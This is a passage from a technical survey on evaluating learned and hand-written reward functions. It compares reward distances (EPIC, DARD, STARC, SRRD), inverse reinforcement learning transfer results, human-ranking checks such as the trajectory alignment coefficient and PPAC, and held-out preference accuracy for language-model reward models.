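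### Impossible transitions and DARD

Because EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, the canonical form includes rewards for moves that can't happen. Gleave and colleagues did this deliberately, since a move that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. But when the reward is a neural network rather than a formula, its value for an impossible move is close to arbitrary, because the training data contain nothing like it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room.

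The problem disappears when the reward depends only on the state reached, because the extra terms in the canonical form then add up to a constant and EPIC becomes a plain correlation over states. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to evaluate rewards from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

For other rewards, Wulfe and colleagues propose the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). It uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could actually follow:

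$$C_{\text{DARD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',U,S'') - R(s,U,S') - \gamma R(S',U,S'')\big]$$

Now $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is a state that can follow $s'$. The last term still contains some impossible moves, because $S''$ need not be reachable from $S'$, but both states are at least near the original transition. The rest of the procedure is the same as for EPIC.

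Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances in two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, a policy steers to a goal past moving obstacles; in Reacher, it moves a robot arm to a target. These are the results with transitions from a random policy:

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: true return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
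| Shaped, with noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression on randomly paired states | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
| Comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The two regression rows isolate the cause. Both use the same method, but for one the researchers paired states at random during training, so the network saw the kinds of moves that EPIC averages over. In Bouncing Balls, this change alone cut the EPIC distance from 0.690 to 0.014, though the resulting policies performed about equally well.

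In Reacher, EPIC rated the comparison-based reward as closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, although the comparison-based reward led to a far worse policy. DARD ranked the two correctly, but their distances differed by only 0.014, while the return was 82 for the regression reward and 33 for the comparison-based one. DARD was useful for ranking these rewards, but a distance of 0.064 alone would not have shown that a reward was bad.

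DARD needs a model of the environment, and the environment must not change much afterwards. Learned models of the dynamics worked nearly as well as exact ones, except with expert transitions in Reacher, where small errors in the predicted states made the distances too low. A more basic limit is that DARD compares each transition with its neighbours. If a robot acts many times a second and its reward changes smoothly, all the neighbours have almost the same reward, so the comparison mostly measures noise. Wulfe and colleagues saw this problem in PointMaze.

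### STARC and what a distance should guarantee

Skalse and colleagues began with the guarantee they wanted and worked back to a distance. They use their stricter measure of regret, which allows for training that stops partway. They call a distance $d$ sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

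A small distance then guarantees low regret. The distance is complete if there is also a positive constant $L$ such that, for any two rewards, some pair of policies meets the same condition and

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

A large distance then guarantees that some switch really would be costly. (The full definition also requires a distance of zero between two rewards if all policies earn the same under each of them.)

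EPIC is neither sound nor complete by these definitions. The home robot shows why it isn't sound. Suppose two rewards share large, arbitrary values for teleporting, which the robot cannot do. On possible moves, one gives a positive value to cleaning and the other gives a negative value of the same size. The canonical rewards are then $N + r$ and $N - r$, where $N$ comes from the teleporting and $r$ from the cleaning. If the standard deviation of $N$ is ten times that of $r$ and the two are uncorrelated, the correlation between the rewards is $(100-1)/(100+1)$, or 0.98, and the distance is 0.10. The two-state rewards that agreed on the best policy were the same distance apart. But these two rewards rank all policies in opposite order, so optimising one gives the worst possible result under the other.

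This doesn't contradict the regret bound for EPIC, because that bound includes the norm of the reward, which the teleporting values make very large. Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss should be compared with the range of returns that policies can achieve, rather than with the norm. That seems right, since a large reward for something impossible shouldn't make a real loss look small. Sampling transitions from real runs, as in PointMaze, keeps impossible moves out of the correlation but not out of the averages in the canonical form.

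EPIC isn't complete either. If two reward functions differ only in their teleporting values, the difference doesn't affect any policy, but the EPIC distance between them is above zero. DARD can fail in the same way. Skalse and colleagues construct a loop of three states where actions have no effect and every possible move has a reward of 0 under both reward functions. The DARD distance is still positive when the two functions assign different values to the impossible moves.

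Both distances wrongly treat some equivalent reward functions as different. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 2 for landing in A and 0 for landing in B has the same average as a reward of 1 for landing in either, so every policy earns the same expected return either way. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution. Changing the reward for an impossible move is the extreme case, because that move has probability zero. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and redistribution.

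Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) removes all three. It is a family of distances, each with a canonical form, a norm for dividing out the scale, and a metric for the final comparison. The most practical canonical form is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ follows the real dynamics and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random. In words, it is how much better or worse the return would be if the policy took action $a$ once before going back to its usual behaviour. Averaging over $S'$ removes redistribution, and the value terms absorb any shaping. In the two-state world, a random policy has a value of 2.75 at A and 2.25 at B, and the formula gives −0.275, 0.275, 0.225 and −0.225, exactly as EPIC does. The two methods come apart once some moves are impossible or depend on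 chance.

Every STARC distance is sound and complete. Skalse and colleagues also prove that any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors, and they describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to measure the distance between rewards. But the constants can be large and depend on the environment, so an evaluator can't use the theorem to judge whether 0.1 is a small distance.

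Unlike EPIC, STARC depends on the dynamics, so a small distance in one maze doesn't guarantee anything about a maze with a different wall, and the evaluator has to recompute it there. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards on a 3-by-3 grid that share an optimal route when every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, one of them favours a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of a cliff with a penalty of 4. EPIC gives a distance of 0.27 between the two rewards without any information about slipping. But no distance that ignores the dynamics can be complete. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, two rewards that depend only on states can differ greatly and still make all policies equally good.

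To compare the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and several random rewards in each. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards, they measured how well each distance correlated with regret for optimal policies. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same L2 norms. EPIC therefore explains about 61% of the variance in regret, and STARC about 73%.

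Details that the theory treats as interchangeable affected the results. Using L1 norms, which add up absolute values, raised STARC to 0.873, while one combination of norms lowered EPIC's canonical form to 0.052. The STARC form still beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations, so its advantage doesn't come from a lucky choice of norms. But the tests used random rewards in tiny environments with known dynamics, so they are weak evidence about neural networks.

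The same researchers then estimated STARC by sampling in Reacher, with hand-written rewards. With L2 norms the distance runs from 0 to 2, and unrelated rewards should be about 1.41 apart. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance from it is 0, had an estimated distance of about 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward, and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, which should be at 2. The order is right, but the numbers are far off. Skalse and colleagues think this is because the estimate adds up absolute values, which makes all noise positive. That can't fully explain the errors, because the estimate for the negative was too low. Noise that made any two rewards look less related would explain both the high and the low estimates, since it pulls every distance towards 1.41.

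### When only some transitions are available

An evaluator with a fixed set of recorded rewards may also lack many of the transitions that EPIC needs. On a 10-by-10 grid there are at least 10,000 pairs of starting and ending squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of those transitions. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) measure the effect on EPIC in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*. They took a constant reward over eight states, shaped it with random potentials, and computed the canonical reward for one transition 1,000 times. With every transition available, the result was always the same. With a third missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77% missing it was 7.36. The usual estimate divides by the full number of transitions, including the missing ones, so the shaping no longer cancels.

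Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over the successors that actually appear in the data:

$$\begin{aligned}C_{\text{SRRD}}(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[&\gamma R(s',U,S_1) - R(s,U,S_2) - \gamma R(S_3,U,S_4)\\ &+ \gamma^2 R(S_1,U,S_5) - \gamma R(S_2,U,S_6) + \gamma R(S_3,U,S_6) - \gamma^2 R(S_4,U,S_5)\big]\end{aligned}$$

$S_1$ and $S_2$ are sets of states that follow $s'$ and $s$. $S_3$ contains all the starting states in the data, and $S_4$ contains their successors. The first line is similar to EPIC, but some of the states' potentials remain because these sets differ. The second line cancels them. It also introduces the potentials of $S_5$ and $S_6$ (the successors of $S_1$ and $S_2$), but each appears twice with opposite signs, so these cancel too.

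The last two terms still require some transitions that the data may lack. Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that, if only such transitions are missing, the upper bound on leftover shaping is a third as large for SRRD as for EPIC, and half as large as for DARD. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the same order in practice. In experiments on 20-by-20 grids, SRRD identified shaped copies of a reward with far fewer transitions. When the agent could only move to adjacent squares, EPIC did little better than a correlation without canonicalisation.

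They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of behaviour, by finding the known agent with the most similar rewards. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and than DARD in 24. Its lead was largest where the researchers had added shaping themselves or used hand-written rewards. On hand-written rewards for the strategy game StarCraft II, SRRD scored 76.5% and EPIC 67.4%. On rewards inferred from behaviour by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, SRRD scored 74.8% and EPIC 74.1%.

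The likely reason is that inferred rewards differ in ways other than shaping. Nyanhongo and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to shaped rewards. With noise up to five times the largest reward, SRRD, DARD and EPIC all performed about as badly as the plain correlation. Noise that large changes which policies are best, so a large distance isn't necessarily wrong. But canonicalisation can only remove shaping, so it gains nothing over plain correlation when the differences come from elsewhere.

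### When the distances are usable

All four distances need a second reward function that can be evaluated on the same transitions. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances for offline evaluation when a dataset includes true rewards, which is mostly the case in simulators and benchmarks. Without a true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and placing more trust in larger clusters, because several methods arrived at a similar result. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the methods used the same data, since they may have learned the same mistakes.

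If both rewards are formulas and the environment may change, EPIC is the natural choice. For a neural network in a stable environment, STARC has the best guarantees. Skalse and colleagues say it takes little computation, but Nyanhongo and colleagues object that estimating a value function for each reward can take about as much as learning a policy. Estimating the value of one fixed policy is easier than finding the best policy, but in a large environment it still means training a network. DARD doesn't need a value function, only single-step predictions. SRRD suits a fixed log of transitions, but it requires more computation than EPIC. With batches of 100, it takes on the order of a million operations instead of ten thousand.

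Whichever distance they choose, evaluators should first measure it between the reference and a shaped copy of the reference. The result should be zero, so any other value gives a rough estimate of the noise. If the shaped copy is already at 0.9, as in Reacher, a distance of 1.0 for a learned reward would mean very little. Evaluators should also repeat the measurement with transitions from different policies, because a reward like Mirage can make a single measurement misleading. This matters even more when the distance is used as a training objective, as EPIC is in *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022), because optimisation may find a reward that matches the reference only on the sampled transitions.

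### Why they are rare for language models

Most of this machinery deals with what happens after an action, but in RLHF the episode usually ends with the response, a setting that *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a contextual bandit. Lambert notes that even implementations that treat each token as an action almost always set the discount factor to 1, because the score applies to the whole response. Since shaping then only adds a constant for each prompt, the canonical form reduces to

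$$C(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{Y}[r(x,Y)]$$

which is the score minus the average score for that prompt.

Subtracting each prompt's average score is still worth doing. Suppose a gold reward model scores two responses to one prompt 1 and 2, and two responses to another prompt 6 and 7. A learned reward model scores the first pair 2 and 1, and the second pair 7 and 6. The raw scores correlate at 0.92, although the learned model ranks both pairs in the wrong order. After subtracting each prompt's average, the correlation is −1 and the distance is 1.

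Finding a reference to compare with is harder. Human labels record which response a person preferred, so there are no reference scores to correlate. A gold reward model provides scores, but researchers can then apply it directly to the responses that a policy or best-of-N produces. Since this answers the question they care about and best-of-N needs no training, measuring the distance instead would save little work.

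They would also have to choose which responses to sample. A correlation over ordinary responses barely reflects how the reward model scores a rare kind that it overrates, and optimisation would make that kind common. Mirage is an example of the same problem, but its maze is small enough for a mixture of two policies to cover, whereas no such mixture covers the space of possible responses.

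## Testing rewards recovered from demonstrations or written for control tasks

The distances in the previous section require a reference reward, which is usually unavailable outside a simulator. A robotics lab is more likely to have recordings of someone doing the task, or a colleague who can watch a few runs and rank them. Evaluators can test a reward with either, but demonstrations rule out fewer rewards than one might expect.

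### What demonstrations leave open

Many rewards fit the same demonstrations, as Ng and Russell recognised when they formally introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. How much ambiguity remains after excluding trivial answers, such as the all-zero reward, depends on the behavioural model, the assumed link between what demonstrators want and what they do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out the remaining ambiguity for the three most common models.

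If the model assumes an optimal demonstrator, the data show which actions are best in each state but not how much worse the others are. Two rewards can agree on every best action and still rank the remaining policies very differently. A model that allows for mistakes gets more out of the same data. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the demonstrator picks an action with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

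where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator prefers better actions. With $\beta = 1$, someone who chooses one of two actions 88% of the time must value it 2 units more than the other. Skalse and Abate prove that, if this model is right, a complete record of the demonstrator's policy leaves only two things open: potential shaping, and S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. The same holds for the maximum causal entropy model, in which the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies, so the remaining ambiguity is harmless.

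But it is harmless only in the environment where the demonstrations took place. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Adding 100 to the reward for landing in A and subtracting 100 for landing in B leaves the average unchanged, so demonstrations there can't distinguish the two rewards. In a new environment where the action leads to A 51% of the time, the same change adds an average of $0.51 \times 100 - 0.49 \times 100 = 2$ each time, which could outweigh the real reward. Using a million instead of 100 would raise that to 20,000. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the dynamics, however small, two rewards can both fit a demonstrator perfectly and still be as far apart as the STARC distance allows.

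Changing the discount factor does similar damage. Shaping with $\gamma = 0.9$ adds $0.9\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. For a policy trained with $\gamma = 0.99$, this equals ordinary shaping minus $0.09\Phi(s')$, so each visit to a state with a potential of 100 incurs a penalty of 9.

The behavioural model can also be wrong. Most algorithms assume that people discount the future exponentially and are indifferent to risk, but psychologists have found a lot of evidence against both assumptions. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate some errors, but that even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability can cause a very large error in the reward. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more realistic model of the demonstrator reduced the error. Building such a model requires information beyond the demonstrations, because it is impossible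 to tell a person's values from their mistakes by their behaviour alone.

### Five criteria that can disagree

Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy alongside the reward, and that policy's true return is the easiest result to report. A high return shows that the imitation worked, but the reward may still be useless for training other policies. In PointMaze, the algorithm's own policies did well, but new policies trained on the same rewards failed. Expected value difference avoids this problem by evaluating a new policy optimised for the recovered reward. It measures that policy's regret in the original environment, so it misses faults that only matter in other environments.

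Another criterion, error in the reward, compares the recovered reward with the true one, usually after fixing a convention such as a zero reward for one chosen action. It can penalise harmless differences, and the result depends on the convention. Error in values compares expected returns from each state or state-action pair. It can be large even when the policy is good, because a good policy requires only the correct ranking of actions within each state. Regret after transfer is the expected value difference measured in an environment with new dynamics. This is closest to how most people want to use a reward, but it covers only the environments the evaluator tried, and a poor result may come from the planning rather than the reward.

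Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) measured several of these at once in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments. The expert demonstrations came from the original simulator, and the new policy had to work in a version with altered clinical dynamics, for which they had plenty of ordinary data but no expert demonstrations.

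The obvious approach, which they call modular, recovers the reward first and then plans with it. Any error left over from fitting the first stage then goes straight into the reward for the second. Their coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of that error, though not the error from estimating the original dynamics. A variant, coupled-offset, starts from the modular solution and learns a correction. These are the results with 2,500 expert episodes and the lowest of three settings for randomness in the new policy (the errors are mean squared errors):

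| Method | Error in reward | Error in state values | Regret after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 5.63 | 83.38 | 0.171 |
| Coupled-offset | 18.62 | 6.42 | 0.168 |
| Coupled | 4.76 | 6.74 | 0.168 |

Coupled-offset has by far the largest reward error of any method, yet it ties for the lowest regret. Hao and colleagues attribute this to measuring every reward relative to giving no treatment, so that a poor estimate for that one action distorted all the others. The value errors, by contrast, overstate the benefit of coupling, which cut them by 92% but reduced regret by only about 2%, because all three methods already chose nearly the same actions. At the other two settings, the coupled method reduced regret by about 4% and 1%. The theory seems sound, but coupling barely improves the treatment policy.

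### When a recovered reward transfers

Since one environment leaves so much open, a natural remedy is to watch experts with the same goal in two. Each environment hides certain changes to the reward, and a change stays hidden only if both environments hide it. Earlier work showed that, if the only such change is adding a constant, the reward transfers to any dynamics. An evaluator can check this condition by computing the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities. (Another option is to allow only rewards that depend on the state.)

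The rank condition assumes that the evaluator knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly it can fail with a finite number of demonstrations. Their example has two states, with a true reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In one environment, actions do not affect where the agent goes. In the other, one action in the first state raises the probability of staying there by a small amount $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ above). The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero.

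With $\beta = 0.01$, a discount factor of 0.9 and the standard entropy bonus, the expert avoids that action 50.2% of the time. An expert with the reversed reward would avoid it 49.8% of the time, and telling the two apart would take tens of thousands of recorded choices. With fewer, the reversed reward fits the data about as well as the true one, and a policy trained on it does badly once actions have real effects.

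Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which measure how close two spaces are to sharing a direction. Each space contains the reward changes that are undetectable in one of the environments. Both spaces always contain constant shifts, so only the remaining angles matter. In the example, these angles shrink to zero as $\beta$ does. If they are wide enough, and both experts are close enough to optimal under the recovered reward, the reward transfers to any dynamics with a bounded loss.

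Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small enough changes in the dynamics. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result because the proof only covers rewards of limited size, which rules out replacing the 100 in the earlier example with a million.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environments from a fixed set to request demonstrations in. It requests them in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks the environment where the expert's behaviour would be most sensitive to what is still uncertain about the reward. They prove that, if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the worst loss across the set shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations,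 at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. In an environment outside the set, an extra loss remains if that environment depends on an aspect of the reward that none of the available ones reveal.

In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave the learner ten randomly generated environments, some much more alike than others, and 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert. They then tested the recovered rewards in 1,000 new environments. The worst-case loss was 0.136 for the two-phase method, 0.196 when the learner cycled through the ten environments, and 0.244 when it stayed in one. Copying the expert's actions from a single environment, without recovering any reward, gave 0.200. Rewards learned in a single environment therefore transferred worse here than a copied policy, contrary to the usual argument for inverse reinforcement learning.

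The largest gain came in a set of 100 small mazes, where a version without the initial round needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. The proof doesn't cover that version, but it does cover the two-phase method, which took about 60 demonstrations to catch up. The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. An expert who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

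### Checking a reward against human rankings

All these criteria except the imitating policy's return require the true reward, and so does that one unless people judge the policy by watching it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that needs only a person's ranking of some runs. It works for hand-written rewards as well as learned ones. Their trajectory alignment coefficient compares that ranking with the one implied by each run's return, using a statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

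$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and $Q$ the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward ties, and $Y_0$ pairs that only the person ties. If they agree on 8 pairs, disagree on 2 and tie none, the score is $(8-2)/\sqrt{10 \times 10} = 0.6$. Without ties, the score is twice the share of pairs on which they agree, minus 1. If the reward instead tied the two pairs on which they disagreed, the score would be $8/\sqrt{10 \times 8}$, or 0.89.

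Positive rescaling doesn't change the coefficient, and neither does potential shaping as long as the two runs in each pair start from the same state or distribution of states. The evaluator can also ask people to rank gambles. Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a driving reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It ranks these three outcomes correctly, so its coefficient is 1. A driver who crashes one time in ten and otherwise arrives safely has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, while most people would not. Adding this driver to the comparison puts one of the six pairs in the wrong order, and the coefficient falls to 0.67. The crash penalty would have to exceed 90 to fix the order.

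The researchers tested whether the coefficient helps people by asking 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for a small grid world where an agent must eat and drink. Everyone saw 12 ranked runs. Participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% with it, and they reported a lower workload with it. However, the "expert" ranking came from the same task metric that the researchers used to judge the trained policies. The study therefore shows that the coefficient conveys a reliable ranking well, but real experts are less consistent.

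The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real judgements. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of runs in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and 11 new practitioners tried to set the eight weights of its reward function. All 11 could see the return of every run they had been shown, but only six also saw the coefficient. Policies trained on those six people's rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small, and the second group's figures (a mean of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20) are what one complete success and four complete failures would give. Even with the coefficient, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

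Muslimani and colleagues therefore also turned the coefficient into a training objective, Soft-TAC, by replacing the count of agreements with a smooth function of the difference in returns. Unlike the usual Bradley–Terry loss, Soft-TAC levels off when the reward is badly wrong about a pair, so a few mistaken labels can't dominate, but correct labels that the reward gets badly wrong lose influence too. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they used it to learn how heavily to reward progress along the track, from pairs of runs labelled by lap time. Soft-TAC produced a weight of 7.0 and the usual loss 0.5, and agents trained with these weights averaged laps of 271 and 278 seconds respectively. In two simulated robot tasks, Soft-TAC's advantage was small or uncertain, and both methods fell far short of training on the true reward. Once a reward has been fitted to the coefficient, a high score on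 the same pairs is no longer evidence that the reward is good, so the evaluator needs to hold some pairs out of training.

### How many rankings are enough

A score of 0.6 from ten pairs is a rough estimate. If the pairs are independent, its standard error is $2\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/10}$, or about 0.25, which is too large to distinguish a decent reward from a mediocre one. With 100 pairs, the standard error falls to 0.08.

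This matches the results of *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), which used the coefficient to choose which rewards to train on. In each round, a language model wrote ten reward functions, and the system trained racing agents on the five with the highest coefficients. A vision-language model then compared the agents, and its preferences went into the dataset for the next round. The researchers later checked, for pairs of rewards, whether the one with the higher coefficient had produced the preferred agent. The predictions were clearly better than chance only with about 100 preferences or more. The system had collected ten per round for at most four rounds, so the researchers concluded that the filter had probably contributed little.

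Even this result may be slightly optimistic, because the preferences used to compute the coefficient came from the same pool of 400 that it was meant to predict. But the labels were noisy, so a careful human ranking might need fewer pairs. The vision-language model agreed with people 74% of the time, while people agreed with one another 79% of the time. In the grid world, Muslimani and colleagues found that scores from 12 runs closely tracked scores from 1,200, but 12 fully ranked runs give 66 pairs, and the grid has only 16 squares. They recommend choosing runs that behave in visibly different ways, since a ranking of similar runs can't reveal a fault that shows up only in other parts of the task.

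### Scoring a reward with automatically ranked policies

Another way to get more out of a few comparisons is to generate the missing behaviour. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, build a ladder of policies between the worse and the better runs in a preference dataset:

1. Train a policy to copy the rejected runs. This is the bottom of the ladder.
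2. Estimate from the preferred runs how valuable each action is to the expert who produced them.
3. Shift the policy towards actions with higher estimated value, repeatedly, and save versions along the way.
4. Run every saved policy from the same starting states and rank them by their return under the reward being tested.
5. Correlate that ranking with the order on the ladder, using Spearman's rank correlation, and average over starting states.

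The result is the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). With five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives 0.9, and reversing the whole ranking gives −1. Producing the ranked policies takes some training, but the evaluator can then use the same policies to test any number of rewards.

Wang and colleagues tested it on a grid world with a locked door and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They compared the true reward with a shaped copy, two versions that added a bonus for an unrelated goal, and an uninformative reward. Lower scores are better for STARC, while higher scores are better for the other two metrics.

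| Reward | Grid: STARC | Grid: trajectory alignment | Grid: PPAC | Cheetah: STARC | Cheetah: trajectory alignment | Cheetah: PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | 1.32 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Small unrelated bonus | 1.66 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Large unrelated bonus | 1.73 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Constant (grid) or random (cheetah) | 1.60 | −1 | −0.94 | 1.89 | −1 | −0.93 |

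PPAC is the only one of the three that treats the shaped copy as equivalent and also separates the two flawed rewards. STARC should give the shaped copy a distance of 0, so its figures mostly reflect noise in the sampled estimate, as they did in Reacher. The comparison unnecessarily disadvantages the trajectory alignment coefficient, because every pair matched a run by a fully trained policy with one by a half-trained policy. Those runs are easy to tell apart, whereas the coefficient's designers recommend using varied runs.

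The bottom row is odd, since an uninformative reward should score about 0. In the grid world, this is likely because a constant positive reward accumulates with every step, so it favours policies that take longer to reach the goal. The random reward's −0.93 is harder to explain and may just be an unlucky draw.

The more serious doubt is whether the ladder is a reliable standard. The proof that each policy is better than the one below it requires the expert's true action values. But if the expert is optimal, as Wang and colleagues assume, demonstrations don't determine those values because, as Skalse and Abate point out, many rewards share the same best actions but differ in how they value the others. The ordering then depends partly on the estimation method, which may put two mediocre policies in the wrong order. In many preference datasets, the preferred run is also only the better of two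 poor attempts. A ladder built from such data would have mediocre behaviour at the top, and a reward could score lower for correctly ranking something else above it.

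## Measuring held-out preference accuracy and checking it against trained policies

For language models, the usual way to compare a reward with human rankings is held-out preference accuracy, the share of labelled comparisons unseen in training in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Developers often use it to choose between reward models because it requires no policy training. That only makes sense if it predicts how good the trained policy will be, and studies have found correlations between accuracy and policy quality ranging from about 0.8 to below zero.

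### Computing the accuracy

The evaluator should hold out whole prompts, because preference datasets often contain several pairs for one prompt. If those pairs are split between the training and test sets, a reward model can score well by remembering which response won. Duplicate prompts cause the same problem. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, lists 2,985 prompts, but Wen and colleagues found only 2,733 distinct ones.

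The reward model then scores both responses in each held-out pair, and the evaluator counts how often the preferred one scores higher. Pairs that the labeller called a tie have no right answer, so the evaluator should leave them out and report how many there were. If the reward model gives both responses in a remaining pair the same score, the evaluator should count that pair as half correct. Otherwise, a model that gives every response the same score could get 0% or 100% accuracy, depending on whether the code counts equal scores as correct.

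A generative reward model is a language model that reads both responses and writes which is better, sometimes after explaining why. Its choice can depend on which response comes first, so the evaluator should run each pair in both orders and give half a point when the choices conflict. If a model makes the same choice in both orders on 80% of pairs and is right on 85% of those, its accuracy is $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.5$, or 78%. Dropping the inconsistent pairs would raise the reported accuracy to 85%.

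With $n$ independent pairs, an approximate 95% interval for an accuracy $A$ is

$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 75% on 1,000 independent pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.7 points. But pairs that share a prompt aren't independent. With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same prompt, 1,000 pairs give as much information as about $1000/(1 + 4 \times 0.3)$, or 455, independent pairs. Resampling whole prompts with replacement and recomputing the accuracy each time gives an interval that accounts for this correlation.

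When two reward models are scored on the same pairs, only the pairs where one is right and the other is wrong affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose they score 76% and 74% on 1,000 independent pairs and disagree on 100 of them, with the first model right on 60 and the second on 40. The difference is 2 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. Treating the two results as separate samples would give a margin of 3.8 points, which could hide a real difference.

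### Ten reward models, each in turn the standard

Wen and colleagues tested how well accuracy predicts the outcome of optimisation. Their ten reward models, trained with different shares of flipped labels, give 90 pairings of a gold model with a proxy. For each pairing, they measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on RewardBench's pairs of responses. They then optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the proxy, once by best-of-N with N = 1,280 and once by PPO without a KL penalty.

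To measure the outcome, they used the normalised drop ratio:

$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)}{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and $\pi_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\pi_{\text{gold}}$ are the policies obtained by optimising against the proxy and the gold model with identical settings. If optimising against the gold model raises the gold score from 1 to 3, and optimising against the proxy raises it only to 2.5, the ratio is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Despite the name, 1 means that the proxy raised the gold score as much as the gold model did, and 0 means that it didn't raise the score at all. Unlike normalised regret, the ratio doesn't require the best and worst possible policies, which nobody can find for a language model.

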